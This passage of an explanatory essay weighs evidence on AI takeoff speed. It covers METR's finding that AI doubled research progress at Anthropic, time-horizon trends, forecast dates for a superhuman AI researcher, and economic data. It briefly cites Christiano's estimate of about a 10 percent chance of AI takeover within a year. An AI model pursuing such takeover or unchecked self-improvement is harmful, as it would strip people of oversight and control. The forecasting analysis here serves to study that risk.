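The shape of Anthropic's curve is also in some doubt. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and thought the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The faster progress might be evidence of a feedback loop, but a one-time jump from a bigger model is not.

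These explanations are partly compatible with METR's. A new training method could have started the acceleration and AI could be helping to sustain it a year later, and METR's 80 percent figure is about the acceleration now. METR also saw much more than the public chart, but its reasons for crediting AI are mostly redacted, so readers have to trust its judgement. The two explanations predict different rates of progress. If Anthropic has only caught up with a method OpenAI already had, its progress should stay about twice as fast as before, whereas progress should keep accelerating if AI is increasingly doing the research.

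### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI improves through better software and more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, software would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If software had contributed two thirds of the progress from the start, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

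Second, better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of the work done:

research speed ∝ (researchers' work)^(1/2) × (experimental computing power)^(1/2)

Making research 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra estimates that it takes about 10 times as much work overall, and compares this to a researcher who gets ten days of work done in each calendar day.

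Her second step is uncertain for the same reason as the estimates of the software feedback loop. If researchers' work gets a weight of one third instead of one half, making research 2.5 times as fast takes almost 16 times as much work, and making it three times as fast takes 27 times as much. It's hard to believe that AI already helps that much. So either experiments are less of a bottleneck than the one-third weight implies, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

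Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but this is weak support for it. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

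Counting code is a worse way to measure productivity. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to the news site Infobae, the company's October securities filing put code contributions per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may count slightly different things, but it is very unlikely that the engineers' productivity rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

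### The length of tasks

METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon currently doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in under ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years.

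The trend seems fairly robust, but the time horizons themselves are less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

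Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete doesn't always take the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

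Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection by comparing extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He uses an 80 percent success rate, which is stricter and gives much shorter horizons. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos would complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, but tasks of only about 6 hours 80 percent of the time. Even at 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons in Naam's comparison are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it completes inside Google.

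At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of progress. If the gap stayed the same size, AI would do real research about 18 months later than the benchmark trend implies, but takeoff could be just as fast when it came. Naam's other finding matters more for takeoff speed. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the benchmark trend overstates how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is now.

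METR's own tests also show AI doing worse where nobody can score the answer quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are what we would expect if research judgement is hard to train.

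### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

A share that grows at least 26-fold in six months can't keep growing at that rate, which would have taken it past 100 percent by mid-November. Such shares usually follow an S-curve, growing fastest in the middle and slowing near the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

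This kind of extrapolation can mislead because companies automate the easiest work first. AI could lead 90 percent of the tasks while people still made the few decisions that determine whether a new model is any good. The share of tasks that AI leads is useful for showing how quickly the division of labour is changing, but less useful for predicting when full automation will arrive, because the last 10 percent of the work may take longer to automate than the first 90 percent.

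### Conditioning a forecast on new data

METR's assessment surprised the AI Futures Project, whose model divides the future into automated coding, automated research judgement and an intelligence explosion. In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4 percent.

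They responded by filtering the model's runs. Each run uses different guesses for the unknown inputs, such as how good AI's research judgement is and how quickly it improves. If 35 out of 1,000 runs show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, filtering discards the other 965 and bases the forecast on those 35. This is conditioning in the same sense as before, because the forecast now estimates when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive given what METR found.

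In the runs that match, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could do all AI research, is February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This requirement removes many of the steepest runs, such as those that climbed from 1.05 in May to 1.7 by November, and the remaining runs take longer to reach full automation.

Several simpler methods give later dates.

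| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

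These dates aren't independent, because most of the methods use data from the same company. Only the filtered model accounts for automation speeding up later progress, which is one reason its date is the earliest.

Filtering is also less reliable when few runs match. A model that gave the observed result less than a 4 percent chance may have the wrong structure, and its surviving runs may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons. One hidden input, research judgement, can be partly checked. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. That doesn't fit easily with METR's finding that AI couldn't design one useful test, although METR tested public models and Anthropic has better ones. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

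The filter also treats 1.7 as exact. If Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, the low end of what METR finds plausible, and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI's share would be about 1.23. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so that result would not have been a surprise.

The forecasters' overall views take these problems into account. All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given a 50 percent chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. All the new figures assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down, which Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to do. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher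 in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it's only a possibility.

### Sooner or faster

News that AI is speeding up research could mean that full automation will come sooner, that progress will accelerate more once it does, or both. Only the second possibility is about takeoff speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier automation, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

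An explosion needs a loop with three links. Better AI has to do more research work, more research work has to produce more progress despite limited computing power, and progress has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI produced a large increase in useful work. On the second, he says the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists had endorsed. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, a possibility he always found more plausible. He changed his view of the third link slightly, because some recent progress came from new methods that were unusually productive.

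His reasoning also applies if sceptics are right that AI didn't cause the speed-up at Anthropic. In that case, the first link is no stronger than people thought, but progress must have become easier for some other reason, which strengthens the third link. Anyone who accepts that the pace of progress has doubled should therefore become at least a little more confident in an explosion, whatever caused the doubling.

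### What Christiano now expects

Christiano's recent statements got a lot of attention because for years he was the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if companies move at full speed and skip precautions that would slow them down.

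Christiano's one in three is conditional on nobody slowing down, while his 10 percent takes into account some chance that somebody does. Because the conditions differ, dividing the second figure by the first to get 30 percent doesn't give his estimate of the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives.

These are forecasts of dates, and they don't show that Christiano has changed his mind about takeoff speed. In his earlier comments on the economic test, he had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 percent, and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is consistent with that. He could have kept the same view of how takeoff would go and come to expect it sooner.

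Still, the futures in that third look unlike what he described in 2018, when he expected weaker AI to transform the world before much stronger AI existed. For world output to double in the four years to November 2027, it would have had to grow about 19 percent a year since late 2023. It has grown about 3 percent a year. So if superintelligence arrives within the year, it will arrive in an economy that AI hasn't transformed. Such a takeoff could still pass his test for a slow one if the economy then took a decade to speed up, but the slow part would come after the dangerous systems existed.

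### The economy

Economic statistics show little sign of takeoff so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had made a large share of workers much more productive, the rate should eventually rise. But it averages office work with plumbing and nursing, and it misses improvements that people don't pay for. Productivity growth can also stay flat while firms learn to use AI, as it did while manufacturers learned to use electricity.

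Total output looks stronger. Axios reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter, partly because of business investment in AI. That is close to the 5 percent at which Davidson's measure of impact takeoff begins, but his figure is for the whole world over a year, not one country over three months. Much of the AI effect also came from building data centres and filling them with chips, which raises output as any construction boom would, whether or not the chips later do anything useful.

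About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. These figures show where AI is spreading but not how much each firm uses it, since a firm that drafts one email a week with AI counts as much as one that has automated its accounts department.

Software provides better evidence because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

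Amdahl's law suggests one explanation. If coding makes up about 36 percent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, releases speed up by 30 percent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest effect, a 180 percent increase, rather than the average. But it shows how AI could get much better at coding with only a modest effect on what customers receive. The effect on downloads is smaller still, because people don't have more time to use new software.

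Revenue responds more quickly. According to Todd, AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold when he wrote in 2026. This is good evidence that customers have come to find AI more useful, since they have to pay for it. But revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, because it also depends on prices, on how many chips a company has to serve its customers, and on whether those customers are other AI start-ups spending investors' money. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had just found that progress had doubled.

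Even very fast revenue growth takes a while to matter to the world economy. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year. If their revenue tripled every year, it would take about three and a half years to reach $5 trillion, the level of output Davidson uses to mark a significant effect. If it grew eightfold every year, it would take a little under two years. Until then, AI could be one of the fastest-growing industries in history and still have an effect on world GDP that is hard to detect.

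### Fast and slow at the same time

AI capabilities could therefore be starting a fast takeoff while their impact starts a slow one. Anthropic's figures come from the kind of place with the fewest obstacles to using AI, while productivity figures mostly come from places where many obstacles remain.

The data so far fit "somewhat slow" reasonably well. AI has been commercially useful for several years, it has improved in many steps, and people still run the companies and governments that use it. But the early part of a fast takeoff could look the same. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, much of the change comes after AI takes over the research, which hasn't happened yet, and a doubled pace of progress at one company is roughly what one would expect shortly before that point.

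Economic data would give little early indication of whether a takeoff was slow or fast. If AI went from doing all AI research to superintelligence in five months, statistical agencies would publish only one or two quarterly growth figures in that time, and the first would mostly cover the months before that period.
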